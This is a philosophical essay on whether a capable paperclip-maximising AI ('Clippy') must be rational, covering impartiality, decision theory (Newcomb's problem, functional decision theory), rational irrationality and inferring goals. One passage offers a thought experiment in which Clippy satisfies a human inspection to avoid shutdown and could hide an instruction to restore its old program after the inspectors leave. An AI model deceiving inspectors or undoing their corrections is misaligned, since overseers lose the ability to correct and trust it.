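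| What "caring about rationality" means | Must a rational Clippy do it? | Does it bring respect for evidence? | Does it bring impartiality among goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the capacity and using it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Valuing it as a means to paperclips | Usually, once it thinks about its own reasoning | Yes, as far as this produces paperclips | No |
| Valuing it for itself | No | Yes | Only if rationality includes impartiality |

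PrawnOfFate's suggestion that judgements about bias are built into rationality doesn't fill the gap in the critic's argument. A rational agent does try to get rid of its biases, and caring only about paperclips looks like an enormous one. But bathroom scales that read two kilos too high are biased because there is a true weight, and Clippy's preference would be biased in the same way only if there were a correct ranking of goals. There may be one, but the critic was trying to reach a conclusion of that kind from rationality alone, and so can't assume it at the start.

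It is also unclear what impartiality would require of Clippy. If it means giving no goal any priority, Clippy would have nothing to aim at. Pearce's proposal to weigh everyone's preferences equally is more definite, but satisfying everyone's preferences is itself a goal that Clippy would need a reason to adopt.

The critic could respond by counting impartiality as part of rationality. That would rescue premise 3 but leave premise 1 without support. Clippy can compare suppliers, test machines and plan ahead without giving any weight to other agents' goals, so it could apparently optimise for paperclips without being rational in this richer sense.

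Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, made a related point about people who ignore morality. He suggested that some philosophers have called such people immoral, to no effect, and now want to make the stronger charge of irrationality. But if rationality requires us to count other people's interests equally with our own, the immoralist can ask "Who cares about rationality?" just as easily as she asked "Who cares about morality?"

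Hubin called the ordinary charge of means-end irrationality "unshruggable" because it judges the agent by her own concerns. Clippy would care if we told it that it was wasting wire, but if we told it that it was being partial to paperclips, it could agree and carry on.

This explains why Clippy is indifferent to the second charge, but it doesn't prove the charge false, since people are sometimes indifferent to criticism they deserve. Hubin claimed only to have found one advantage of theories that base reasons on desires, and he left other objections to those theories unanswered.

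### Whether reasons must be shareable

The Kantian tradition has an argument from rationality to impartiality that is better than anything in the 2013 thread. Thomas Nagel gave a well-known version in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose you are hurting someone, and he asks how you would like it if he did the same to you. You would dislike it, but Nagel thought you would also resent it, which means you would think he had a reason to stop. That reason must be that the pain is somebody's, since the fact that it is *yours* in particular means nothing special to him. But then you have the same reason to stop hurting him.

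The example rests on the claim that each of us can think of himself from the inside and also as one person among many, all equally real. Nagel argued that our judgements about reasons should keep their motivating force when we move from the first view to the second. He compared someone whose judgements lose that force to a solipsist, who can't fully believe in other minds.

Korsgaard added an argument about language in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). If you call my name as I walk away, I can't hear it as mere noise, and I have at least a weak reason to stop. She compared reasons to the meanings of words, which Wittgenstein had argued could not be private to one person. In her view, a consideration that could count only for me wouldn't be a reason.

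If this is right, either paperclips give everyone a reason to make them, which nobody but Clippy will accept, or they give Clippy no reason to make them either.

The standard reply is that a reason can be general without being shared in this way. Clippy can accept the principle that every agent has reason to promote its own terminal goal. This principle gives Clippy a reason to make paperclips and a stamp collector a reason to collect stamps. Similarly, a chess player can understand why her opponent has a reason to attack her king without having any reason to help him. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, and Nagel himself later accepted that some exist. Hubin noted that preferences can also be agent-relative, as when I would rather someone else kill an innocent person than do it myself.

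A determined Kantian will answer that considerations like these aren't really reasons. Clippy could grant that paperclips matter only to Clippy, and that it therefore has no reason, in the Kantian sense, to make them. It could still go on making them, because it can choose between two machines just by estimating how many paperclips each will produce. This doesn't refute the Kantian claim that Clippy isn't fully rational. But the critic wanted to show that an agent as capable as Clippy could not stay fixed on paperclips, and Clippy's failure to meet a Kantian standard doesn't show that.

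Nagel's argument also works better against an egoist, who thinks that his own pain matters because it is his, than against Clippy. Clippy wants there to be paperclips, whoever makes them, and if a rival could make more from the same wire, Clippy should hand the wire over. Thinking of itself as one agent among many doesn't change its goal. Clippy could even consistently hold that everyone ought to make paperclips. The rest of us would disagree, but to explain why, we would have to say what is worth wanting, and the requirement that reasons be shareable doesn't settle that.

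## Where rational choice and actual success come apart

How many paperclips Clippy ends up with depends on much besides how well it chooses. On the success reading, though, Clippy is instrumentally rational to the extent that it ends up with more paperclips. This reading has some appeal, because a disposition to take means to its ends matters to Clippy only for the paperclips that result. If optimising also means having an effect on the world, then instrumental rationality and optimising are both defined by results, and the claim that they are identical can hardly be false.

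### Luck and honest mistakes

In 1700 King Carl of Sweden and 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large. Most historians think the attack was irrational, because it was almost certain to fail. But an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won. The *Decision Theory FAQ* takes this example from a textbook by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Peterson calls a decision *right* if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and *rational* if the agent does what she has most reason to do at the time. By these definitions, Carl's decision was right but irrational.

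The woman who wants a gin and tonic and unknowingly pours petrol makes the opposite kind of mistake. If nothing about the bottle was suspicious, her decision was rational but not right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her to separate two theories of what people have reason to do. On one theory, she has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her desires if her beliefs about her circumstances were true, so she has reason to mix the drink. On the other, her reasons depend on her actual circumstances, so she has no reason to mix it. A friend who knows what is in the bottle should stop her, but it would be odd for the friend to accuse her of thinking badly.

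The same thing can happen with Clippy's two machines. Suppose Clippy runs A, the better bet, but A is faulty and makes only 200 clips. A rival with the same information tosses a coin, runs B and makes 1,000. On the success reading, the rival was more rational. But Clippy could not have used that standard to choose a machine, because it didn't know which one would make more clips.

Someone could accept this and call Carl and the coin-tosser rational. That would save the identity claim, but then we couldn't say whether a general had chosen rationally until we knew what the weather did. Most people want "rational" to describe a standard a general could try to meet on the morning of the battle.

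### Optimisation as an effect on the world

Some definitions of optimisation ignore how the optimiser makes its choices. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring it in bits. We need a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and some way of measuring how many there are, which may be plain counting. We then find the fraction *f* of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one. The optimisation power is

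log₂(1/f)

Suppose a heap of wire, left alone, is equally likely to end up in any of 1,024 states, and only four of them contain at least as many paperclips as the state Clippy brings about. Then *f* is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and Clippy has exerted 8 bits of optimisation. Each extra bit halves *f*.

Carl also scores well on this measure. If one in 64 of the ways the battle might have gone was as good for him as the actual one, his victory is worth 6 bits, whether it came from tactics or snow. Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in coin tosses, where any sequence of 30 looks like a 30-bit achievement if we suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answered that we should describe something as an optimiser only when this helps us predict what happens and no simpler description would do as well. We don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads, for example, if saying that it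 always does predicts the tosses equally well.

He also suggested that we could score a plan instead of an outcome, by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Carl's plan would presumably do badly on that test. But the test doesn't measure success, since a plan can have a high expected utility and still fail.

A commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain. The objection is still a problem for the success reading. A Clippy with a factory will make more paperclips than an equally clever Clippy with a pair of pliers, but it seems wrong to call the first Clippy more rational for that.

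Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, focuses on robustness instead of improbability. He describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. A team building a house is an example, because if someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Carl's victory would probably fail this test too, since a change in the weather would have undone it.

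But Flint's definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and a tree that keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. He compared the ball on its own with a ball helped by a robot, a more robust system because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint treated this as a difference of degree, and set aside the question of whether optimisation requires intentions.

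Natural selection counts as an optimiser in the same broad sense. It has produced eyes and wings, which would almost never form by chance. It has no beliefs or plans; eyes improved because organisms with better eyes tended to leave more offspring.

A defender of the identity claim can reply that it applies only to agents with goals, and that neither a tree nor natural selection has a goal in the way Clippy does. That is fair, and I think it makes luck the better counterexample.

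But if a thing needs beliefs and goals before its optimising counts as rationality, then being rational involves more than producing the result.

### Newcomb's problem in paperclips

The success reading can deal with luck by counting average results. Carl would have lost most of his battles if he had kept attacking armies ten times the size of his own, and the woman would usually have got her gin. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a standard of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory*, judging an agent by how much utility we should expect it to get, on average, if it faces the same problem repeatedly. The test case for this standard is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

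In a paperclip version of Newcomb's problem, Clippy faces an open box of 1,000 clips and a closed box. It can take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor predicted its choice. If the predictor expected Clippy to take only the closed box, it made 1,000,000 clips and put them in that box. Otherwise it left the closed box empty. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, and Clippy knows all this. The predictor will melt down any clips that Clippy leaves behind.

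| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists calculate an act's expected utility from the probability of each state *given that the agent does the act*. If Clippy takes only the closed box, that box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 clips. If Clippy takes both, the closed box is only 1 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 clips. On this view, Clippy should therefore take only the closed box.

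Causal decision theorists count only what an act can cause. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing Clippy does now will change that. If *q* is Clippy's probability that the closed box is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*q* clips and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Clippy should therefore take both, whatever *q* is.

The two theories usually agree. On both, for example, the would-be coat thief should consider the risk of a charge, because stealing the coat raises it. They disagree in Newcomb's problem because Clippy's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box but doesn't affect it. With these numbers, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for taking one box to have the higher evidential expectation.

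### "Why ain'cha rich?"

We should expect 100 one-boxing Clippies to collect 99 million clips in total, compared with about 1.1 million for 100 two-boxing Clippies. One-boxers therefore often ask two-boxers why their supposedly smarter choice leaves them with fewer clips.

Lewis (1981), a committed two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose there was no million to be had. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Anyone who is good at predicting people can reward irrational choices in advance, and rational people will then do badly.

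*Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft section of the *Decision Theory FAQ*, quotes a longer version of this reply from the philosopher James Joyce. Irene takes one box and gets rich, while Rachel takes both and doesn't. When Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her, Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Because Rachel is the type of person who takes both boxes, and the predictor knew it, the most she could get was $1,000, and her only choice was whether to take it.

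The draft compares this to a case in which a gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and a disease. People who don't chew gum are healthier on average, but they would be foolish to taunt those who do. Chewing doesn't cause the disease, so a chewer who quits loses the pleasure of gum without lowering their risk. Two-boxers think one-boxers make the same mistake when they leave the open box behind.

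In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain'cha rich?’*, Ahmed and Price (2012) argue that if everyone knows in advance that one way of choosing does better on average, then it is rational to choose that way. They don't think it is enough to object that the problem rewards irrationality.

Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff. He wanted both sides to agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that a one-boxer can consistently deny this. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now fill the closed box only for agents it expects to choose irrationally *by evidential standards*. Whichever choice that is, the announcement makes it excellent evidence of a million clips, and therefore rational by those same standards, so the predictor can't keep its promise. Evidential theorists therefore never have to admit that their theory leaves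 people foreseeably poorer in this way, whereas causal theorists do. Lewis still favoured taking both boxes. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

### Rationality as winning

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the one-boxers about Newcomb's problem but think evidential theory gives the wrong answer in other cases. In their example, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth 1,000 units of utility to the agent, and avoiding a death from cancer is worth 1,000,000. The standard evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up 1,000 units and is no less likely to have cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory on which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

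Their proposal, functional decision theory, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into actions. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 if someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 into each, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor's accurate model of Clippy will nearly always give the same answer as Clippy. If Clippy's function outputs "take one box", the closed box is probably full. The lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decisions, so the agent treats its link with smoking as a mere correlation and smokes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended the theory in an academic journal.

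Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining that someone offers a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. She would eagerly accept one that took effect before the prediction and made her take a single box. In the paperclip version, this commitment would raise the number of clips Clippy expects from 11,000 to 990,000, so even a causal Clippy should give up as many as 979,000 clips for it. She would turn down the other commitment, which would stop her from smoking, because it wouldn't protect her from cancer. The two problems therefore differ by the causal theorist's own standards.

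They also reject the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. A problem would be unfair if, for example, its predictor paid only agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet.

Critics reply that in some cases the theory seems to make an agent give up a certain gain. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted you would go right, and she left a note telling you so. Functional decision theorists should take the left box, because if their decision function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly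 have left the bomb out. MacAskill thinks this is absurd. He argues that when you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the better one.

Suppose the bomb would destroy a billion of Clippy's paperclips, and Clippy would lose 100 by taking the box on the right. If Clippy is disposed to go left, it meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, so it loses on average about a thousandth of a trillionth of a clip, whereas if it is disposed to go right, it nearly always loses 100. Before the prediction is made, then, it is better for Clippy to be disposed to go left. But once Clippy is looking at the bomb, it will save nearly a billion clips by going right.

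The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes. An agent who can see a million in one box and a thousand in the other does better by taking both, and so does an agent who can see that the first box is empty. Agents who use functional decision theory come out ahead only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the million. Schwarz thinks this makes sense to count if you are an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But even then, the best design depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents who use functional decision theory.

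MacAskill objects that "gets the most utility" could describe acts, agents or decision procedures, and that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between these. He adds that a predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without modelling Clippy's reasoning at all. Functional decision theorists would then seem to have to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though taking one would be just as profitable as before. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open how to work out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Schwarz considers this a serious gap, since we have no good account of how to suppose something mathematically impossible.

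### Why the goal does not settle the dispute

Wanting as many paperclips as possible doesn't tell Clippy which of these theories to use. Three Clippies with the same goal and the same information could choose as follows:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Take one box | Don't smoke | Pay for the box on the right |
| Causal | Take both | Smoke | Pay for the box on the right |
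| Functional | Take one box | Smoke | Take the box with the bomb |

We can read the middle column in clips by supposing that smoking somehow yields 1,000 of them.

Sometimes the goal does make the theories agree. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent and her psychological twin each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. A selfish causal theorist refuses to cooperate, because refusing gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. But suppose the payoffs are in paperclips and the twins are two copies of Clippy. Clippy doesn't care who has the paperclips, so it adds up both payoffs. Cooperating raises the total from 1,001,000 to 2,000,000 if the other copy cooperates, and from 2,000 to 1,001,000 if it refuses, so even a causal Clippy will cooperate. Schwarz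 makes the general point that we can often get cooperative behaviour by changing what an agent cares about rather than its decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes produces 1,000 more paperclips if we hold the contents of the closed box fixed. But agents who take only the closed box end up with 979,000 more on average than agents who take both. Both comparisons are correct. To decide which comparison to act on, Clippy needs a view about what to hold fixed when it compares its options, and its desire for paperclips doesn't supply one.

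Picking the theory that would yield the most clips is itself a choice, so Clippy needs a decision theory to evaluate it. A causal Clippy that expects to meet the predictor tomorrow will want to turn itself into a one-boxer tonight. If it first hears of the problem only when the boxes are in front of it, it will see no point in changing. An evidential Clippy will take one box in either situation without changing. In cases like this, the instruction to optimise for clips is therefore incomplete, and so is the identity claim, unless its defender says which theory "optimising" refers to.

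### When it pays to become irrational

Causal theorists can admit that it would pay to become a one-boxer before the prediction because they distinguish an act from the disposition behind it. Parfit illustrated this distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case based on Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. Ignoring the threat is dangerous, but so is opening the safe, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them identifying him. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little to gain by staying.

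It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" and used it to reject the principle that it can't be irrational to act on a motive if it is rational to acquire that motive and irrational to get rid of it.

David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. He also pointed out that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit removed this advantage from the story. The robber now sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. While he waits for the robber to leave, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, yet on Gauthier's view it is rational, because it comes from a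 disposition that is protecting the man's family. Parfit found that hard to believe, and it does seem to stretch the word "rational" a long way.

In Parfit's other example, one of two men on a desert island keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, whose only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. This works until the first man, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to think that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that ignoring threats had saved the second man's life some time ago. Even the revised view then implies that he should keep the coconut and let himself be killed.

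Clippy could be in a similar position. In the 2013 exchange, one commenter imagined humans strong enough to destroy Clippy, and suggested that Clippy might make itself less rational to appease them if that would lead to more paperclips. Suppose the humans will inspect Clippy's program once, and will shut it down unless they find a rule that makes it always choose whichever machine it considers worse. If Clippy installs the rule, it will run machine B every day and expect 520 clips a day instead of the 680 it could expect from A. But it would make none if it were shut down, so it should install the rule.

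The humans then leave and never return. Each morning Clippy calculates that A would produce 160 more clips, but it runs B anyway. Running A would no longer put it in any danger, so by the standard of expected utility it acts irrationally every day. Refusing the rule would still have been a mistake. If the humans had inspected Clippy carelessly, it might have done even better by hiding an instruction to restore its old program after they left, as the commenter also suggested.

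The humans might go further and require Clippy to *believe* that running the worse machine is rational. Clippy would then have a good reason to acquire the belief, but this wouldn't make the belief true. Parfit argued for this by supposing that a theory of rationality implies we should make ourselves believe a second theory that contradicts it. The second theory is false if the first is true, and if the first is false, its implications don't support the second.

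Clippy's bargain with the humans fits the narrow claim well, because Clippy gives up part of its rationality as soon as doing so produces more paperclips. It fits the broad claim less well, because installing the rule is the best way to optimise for paperclips, yet it makes Clippy choose irrationally every morning.

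## Whether an agent can fail to pursue its own goal

The Clippy that installed the humans' rule runs machine B, the worse machine, every morning. This seems an obviously bad choice if we assume that Clippy still wants paperclips, but someone who had only watched it might conclude that it now wants to run machine B and does so flawlessly.

The problem of error arises if we always adjust our account of an agent's goal to fit what the agent does, because then no agent can fail to pursue its goal. The identity claim would be true, but only because "optimising for a goal" would mean doing whatever one does, so we would learn nothing about an agent by hearing that it was rational.

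For an agent to be rational, failure only has to be possible in principle. A calculator that never makes a mistake still gives correct answers, because the answer to 7 × 8 doesn't depend on what the calculator displays. A flawless Clippy could be rational in the same way, as long as something besides its behaviour on each occasion determines what its goal is.

### A utility function for a rock

Call everything a system does, together with everything that happens to it, its *history*, and let *h\** be the history that some system actually produces. Now define a utility function over all possible histories:

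u(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

The system scores 1, the maximum, so nothing it could have done would have scored higher. A rock that lies on a beach for a thousand years also scores 1 on a function of this kind, and would have scored 0 if it had rolled into the sea.

Chance complicates the proof slightly, because the same behaviour can then lead to different histories. Let π be the rule for how the system behaves at each point, given what has happened so far. If *u(h)* is 1 whenever the system follows π throughout *h*, and 0 otherwise, then following π has an expected utility of 1 whatever the probabilities are, and no other behaviour can have a higher one. The compulsive loser that always picks its worst option also maximises expected utility in this sense, since π can be the rule "pick the option that yields the fewest paperclips".

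The trick matters in AI safety because some readers have concluded from coherence arguments that a highly capable AI would have to be goal-directed, like Clippy. These arguments aim to show that an agent who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that any observed history is consistent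 with coherence.

Katja Grace (2021), in her AI Impacts essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah about the wider lesson. She thought coherence arguments still imply that agents are pushed towards goals. But she also showed how hard it is to prove that an agent is incoherent. An airline could claim to have pumped money out of a passenger who paid for flights and ended up back at home, but the passenger wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that just twitches might care about the exact pattern of its twitches.

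Shah seems right about what follows from coherence alone. There may still be good reasons to expect goal-directed AI. For example, developers who reward a system for the later results of its actions might well produce one that cares about results. But that expectation is based on how the system is trained, and we couldn't have derived it from the mathematics of expected utility.

Another difference from Clippy is that we can't write down the rock's utility function until we know what the rock does, so the function never helps us predict anything. If we know that Clippy wants paperclips and thinks A is probably the good machine, we can predict that it will run A, and we might be wrong.

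### When choice defines preference

Some economists and decision theorists define preference in a way that raises the same problem. In the strictest version of revealed preference theory, preferring one option to another means choosing it over the other, so nobody can choose the option they prefer less.

Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, sets out Bermúdez's case against this view. On this view, an agent can still use decision theory to make its preferences consistent with one another, but the theory can't restrict what the agent chooses in a new situation or explain any choice. For example, "Clippy ran A because it preferred to" would only mean that Clippy ran A.

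One remedy is to say that a choice reveals a preference only when it matches the agent's stated preference. Bermúdez thinks this leads to a regress. Suppose a smoker says she would rather not smoke, and then lights a cigarette. Her choice conflicts with what she said, so she has to decide which to endorse. To decide rationally, she would need a considered preference about that, which she may not have either.

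He also considers letting utility measure how good outcomes really are, which would make it possible for agents to choose wrongly. But this doesn't help a defender of Clippy, because it would judge Clippy by a standard of value that Clippy may not share. The defender needs a goal that is Clippy's own and that Clippy can still fail to pursue.

### The man on the windowsill

David Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, so only beliefs can be mistaken. Beliefs represent the world, whereas desires, intentions and actions don't represent anything and so can't be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with a driver who is heading for Memphis and stays on a road that doesn't go there. Strictly speaking, Hume would find fault with the driver's belief about the road, but not with his intention to stay on it. On this view, Clippy could be wrong about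 which machine is better, but if its belief were correct, nothing it then did could be a mistake.

John Broome's counterexample is a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he can escape only through an open window. He sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. None of his beliefs is false, yet he seems to be a clear case of instrumental irrationality. Hume would have to say either that this could never happen or that it is not irrational.

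The driver poses the opposite problem for Hume. Like the woman who mistook petrol for gin, he has a false belief but coherent intentions, so a false belief isn't enough to make someone instrumentally irrational either.

Kant's account seems to go wrong in a different way. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He called this proposition analytic, meaning true because of the concepts it contains. He restated it a few lines later, saying that if I *fully* will the effect, I will the action it requires. Without these two qualifications, the windowsill case would be a contradiction, because the man's failure to go through the window would prove that he didn't will to live.

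But Kant also described the rule about means as an imperative, and he thought imperatives apply only to a will that can disobey them. The encyclopedia therefore suggests reading him as saying that if you will an end, *rationality requires* you to will the means. On this reading, the man on the windowsill can will to live and still do what rationality forbids.

Christine Korsgaard tried to explain how an agent can fail to pursue its own goal. She argued that nobody can follow a rule that is impossible to break, a requirement Douglas Lavin later named the "error constraint". The rule that we must take the means to our ends therefore can't simply describe what willing an end is. Her solution is that to will an end is to commit yourself to taking the means. You can't will the end without making this commitment, but you can will it and then fail to keep the commitment. One of her examples is a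 woman who resolves to get over her fear of roller coasters by riding one, but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. According to Korsgaard, the woman has broken a commitment that she really had.

One difficulty is that people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in and would never prescribe to themselves, and they can do this well or badly. Clippy might likewise pursue paperclips very efficiently without making anything we would call a commitment.

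Korsgaard also argued that if she always let fear or laziness stop her, she would never really will an end, and would no longer exist as an agent. This is a poor reason to take the means on any particular occasion, since one lapse won't destroy anybody's agency. But it does suggest a sensible limit on how often an agent can fail to take the means to its ends and still count as having them. The man on the windowsill has presumably spent decades eating meals and avoiding traffic, so we have good grounds for thinking that he wants to live. The defective Clippy from the regress argument never takes the means to any of its supposed ends, so we have no such grounds in its case, and it may not have ends at all.

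### Finlay's case against instrumental irrationality

Stephen Finlay accepts the conclusion that Korsgaard wanted to avoid. He argues in *Against All Reason?* that nobody can intend an end without also intending the means they believe necessary to it.

Finlay sets two conditions for a genuine norm of reason: it must be possible to violate, and it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it. A norm requiring us to take the means to everything we desire would be easy to violate but unreasonable, since someone might long for world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. Finlay's best version of the norm therefore replaces desire with intention. Under this version, if you intend an end and believe that some act is the necessary means, you ought either to intend the act or to stop intending the end. He thinks this is entirely reasonable,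 but only because nobody can violate it, so it fails the first condition.

Suppose you are crossing a dark room and intend to spot the kitten so that you don't step on it. Finlay says that to intend this is to intend to do whatever it takes. You believe it takes turning on the light. It doesn't immediately follow that you intend to turn on the light. Turning on the light will also startle the fish, and you don't intend to startle the fish, although you know you will do both by the same action.

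Finlay closes the gap by treating an intention as a disposition to keep one's deliberation aimed at a target. If the switch doesn't work, you will look for another way to light the room, but not for another way to startle the fish. As long as you believe that you need the light to see the kitten, your efforts to do whatever it takes will be aimed at turning on the light. For Finlay, that is all it means to intend to turn on the light. On his view, then, if you intend to spot the kitten and believe you need the light to do so, you already intend to turn it on.

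Finlay then redescribes the usual examples. A smoker who resolves to quit and has another cigarette may reason that he can still quit tomorrow. If he has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay can't imagine him lighting up while he still intends to keep that resolution. The smoker must have abandoned it, or deceived himself by changing it, perhaps by noting that the deadline hasn't passed in another time zone. The woman at the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it. Finlay would presumably add that the man on the windowsill has stopped intending to live, or has lost sight of the danger.

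Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental irrationality is possible. In his view, failing to take the means to an end doesn't prove that someone lacks the end, because they may still feel conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay replies in a note that we also feel these things about ends we merely desire or think we ought to have, which seems fair.

Forgetfulness is a harder case for Finlay. People keep many of their intentions while thinking about something else, so a man can intend to post a letter today and walk past the postbox. Finlay suggests that this is really a failure of memory, or that the man didn't intend to post the letter at that moment. He also points out that philosophers who believe in instrumental irrationality aren't usually thinking of absent-mindedness.

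A better objection starts from Finlay's own account, on which an intention is a disposition. A disposition can presumably fail to operate. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and a relay sticks, the room may cool to 15, but the thermostat is still set to 20 and will warm the room again once somebody frees the relay. The man could similarly have kept his intention to live while it failed to guide his deliberation. To rule this out, Finlay needs the claim that an intention *never* fails to guide deliberation while it lasts, but the kitten example shows only how an intention normally works.

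His argument is also limited to means that the agent believes are necessary. He acknowledges in a note that choosing a worse means for no good reason might be a real kind of irrationality, though he thinks he could extend the argument to exclude this too. Clippy makes this kind of mistake each morning, so the argument as it stands doesn't rule it out.

### Finding the goal inside the agent

We can tell what temperature a broken thermostat is set to by looking at its dial. Perhaps an agent's goal is also something inside it, which we can identify by what it causes.

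*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed only to find anything that appears blue and shoot it with a laser. Nothing in its program represents the amount of blue in the world or compares ways of reducing it, though an observer might infer that the robot wants there to be less blue. The essay concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything, and that trying to patch its supposed goal to allow for cases like holograms is a form of overfitting.

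Clippy differs from this robot if it has a state that represents paperclips as the thing to increase and that combines with its beliefs to select its actions. We could then identify a mistake as a fault somewhere between the goal and the action. The humans' rule is such a fault, because it makes Clippy run B even though Clippy still works out that A is the better machine.

However, an inner state has to guide behaviour much of the time to count as a goal, and labelling it one isn't enough. If a programmer writes "maximise paperclips" in a file that no part of the system ever reads, that doesn't give the system the goal of maximising paperclips. Goals therefore still depend partly on performance under this test, but an agent can fail to pursue its goal on a particular occasion.

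### Simplicity, prediction and intervention

Often we can't look inside an agent, or can't interpret what we find there. Daniel Dennett's test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) requires neither. He suggested that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He also noticed the problem of the rock, using a lectern as his example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't already predict.

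If we also prefer simple explanations, we can say that an agent made a mistake in pursuing its goal. Suppose a chess player makes forty good moves and then leaves her queen undefended. It is simpler to suppose that she wants to win and blundered than that she wanted to play exactly those forty-one moves. The simpler explanation also helps us predict her next game.

Unfortunately, simplicity doesn't always give the right answer. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong studied the problem of inferring what an agent wants when we don't know how rational it is. As Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue, a preference for simple explanations can't solve it. An observer has to infer both a goal and a way of choosing, and very different pairs can produce the same behaviour. For instance, all of these would lead an agent to run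 machine A:

| Goal | Way of choosing |
|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Take the option with the highest expected score |
| As few paperclips as possible | Take the option with the lowest expected score |
| To follow the rule "run the machine with the higher expected yield" | Take the option with the highest expected score |

The second pair is hardly more complicated than the first, since it just reverses the goal and the way of choosing. Observing more of Clippy's choices wouldn't help us decide between the pairs, because both produce the same choice in every case.

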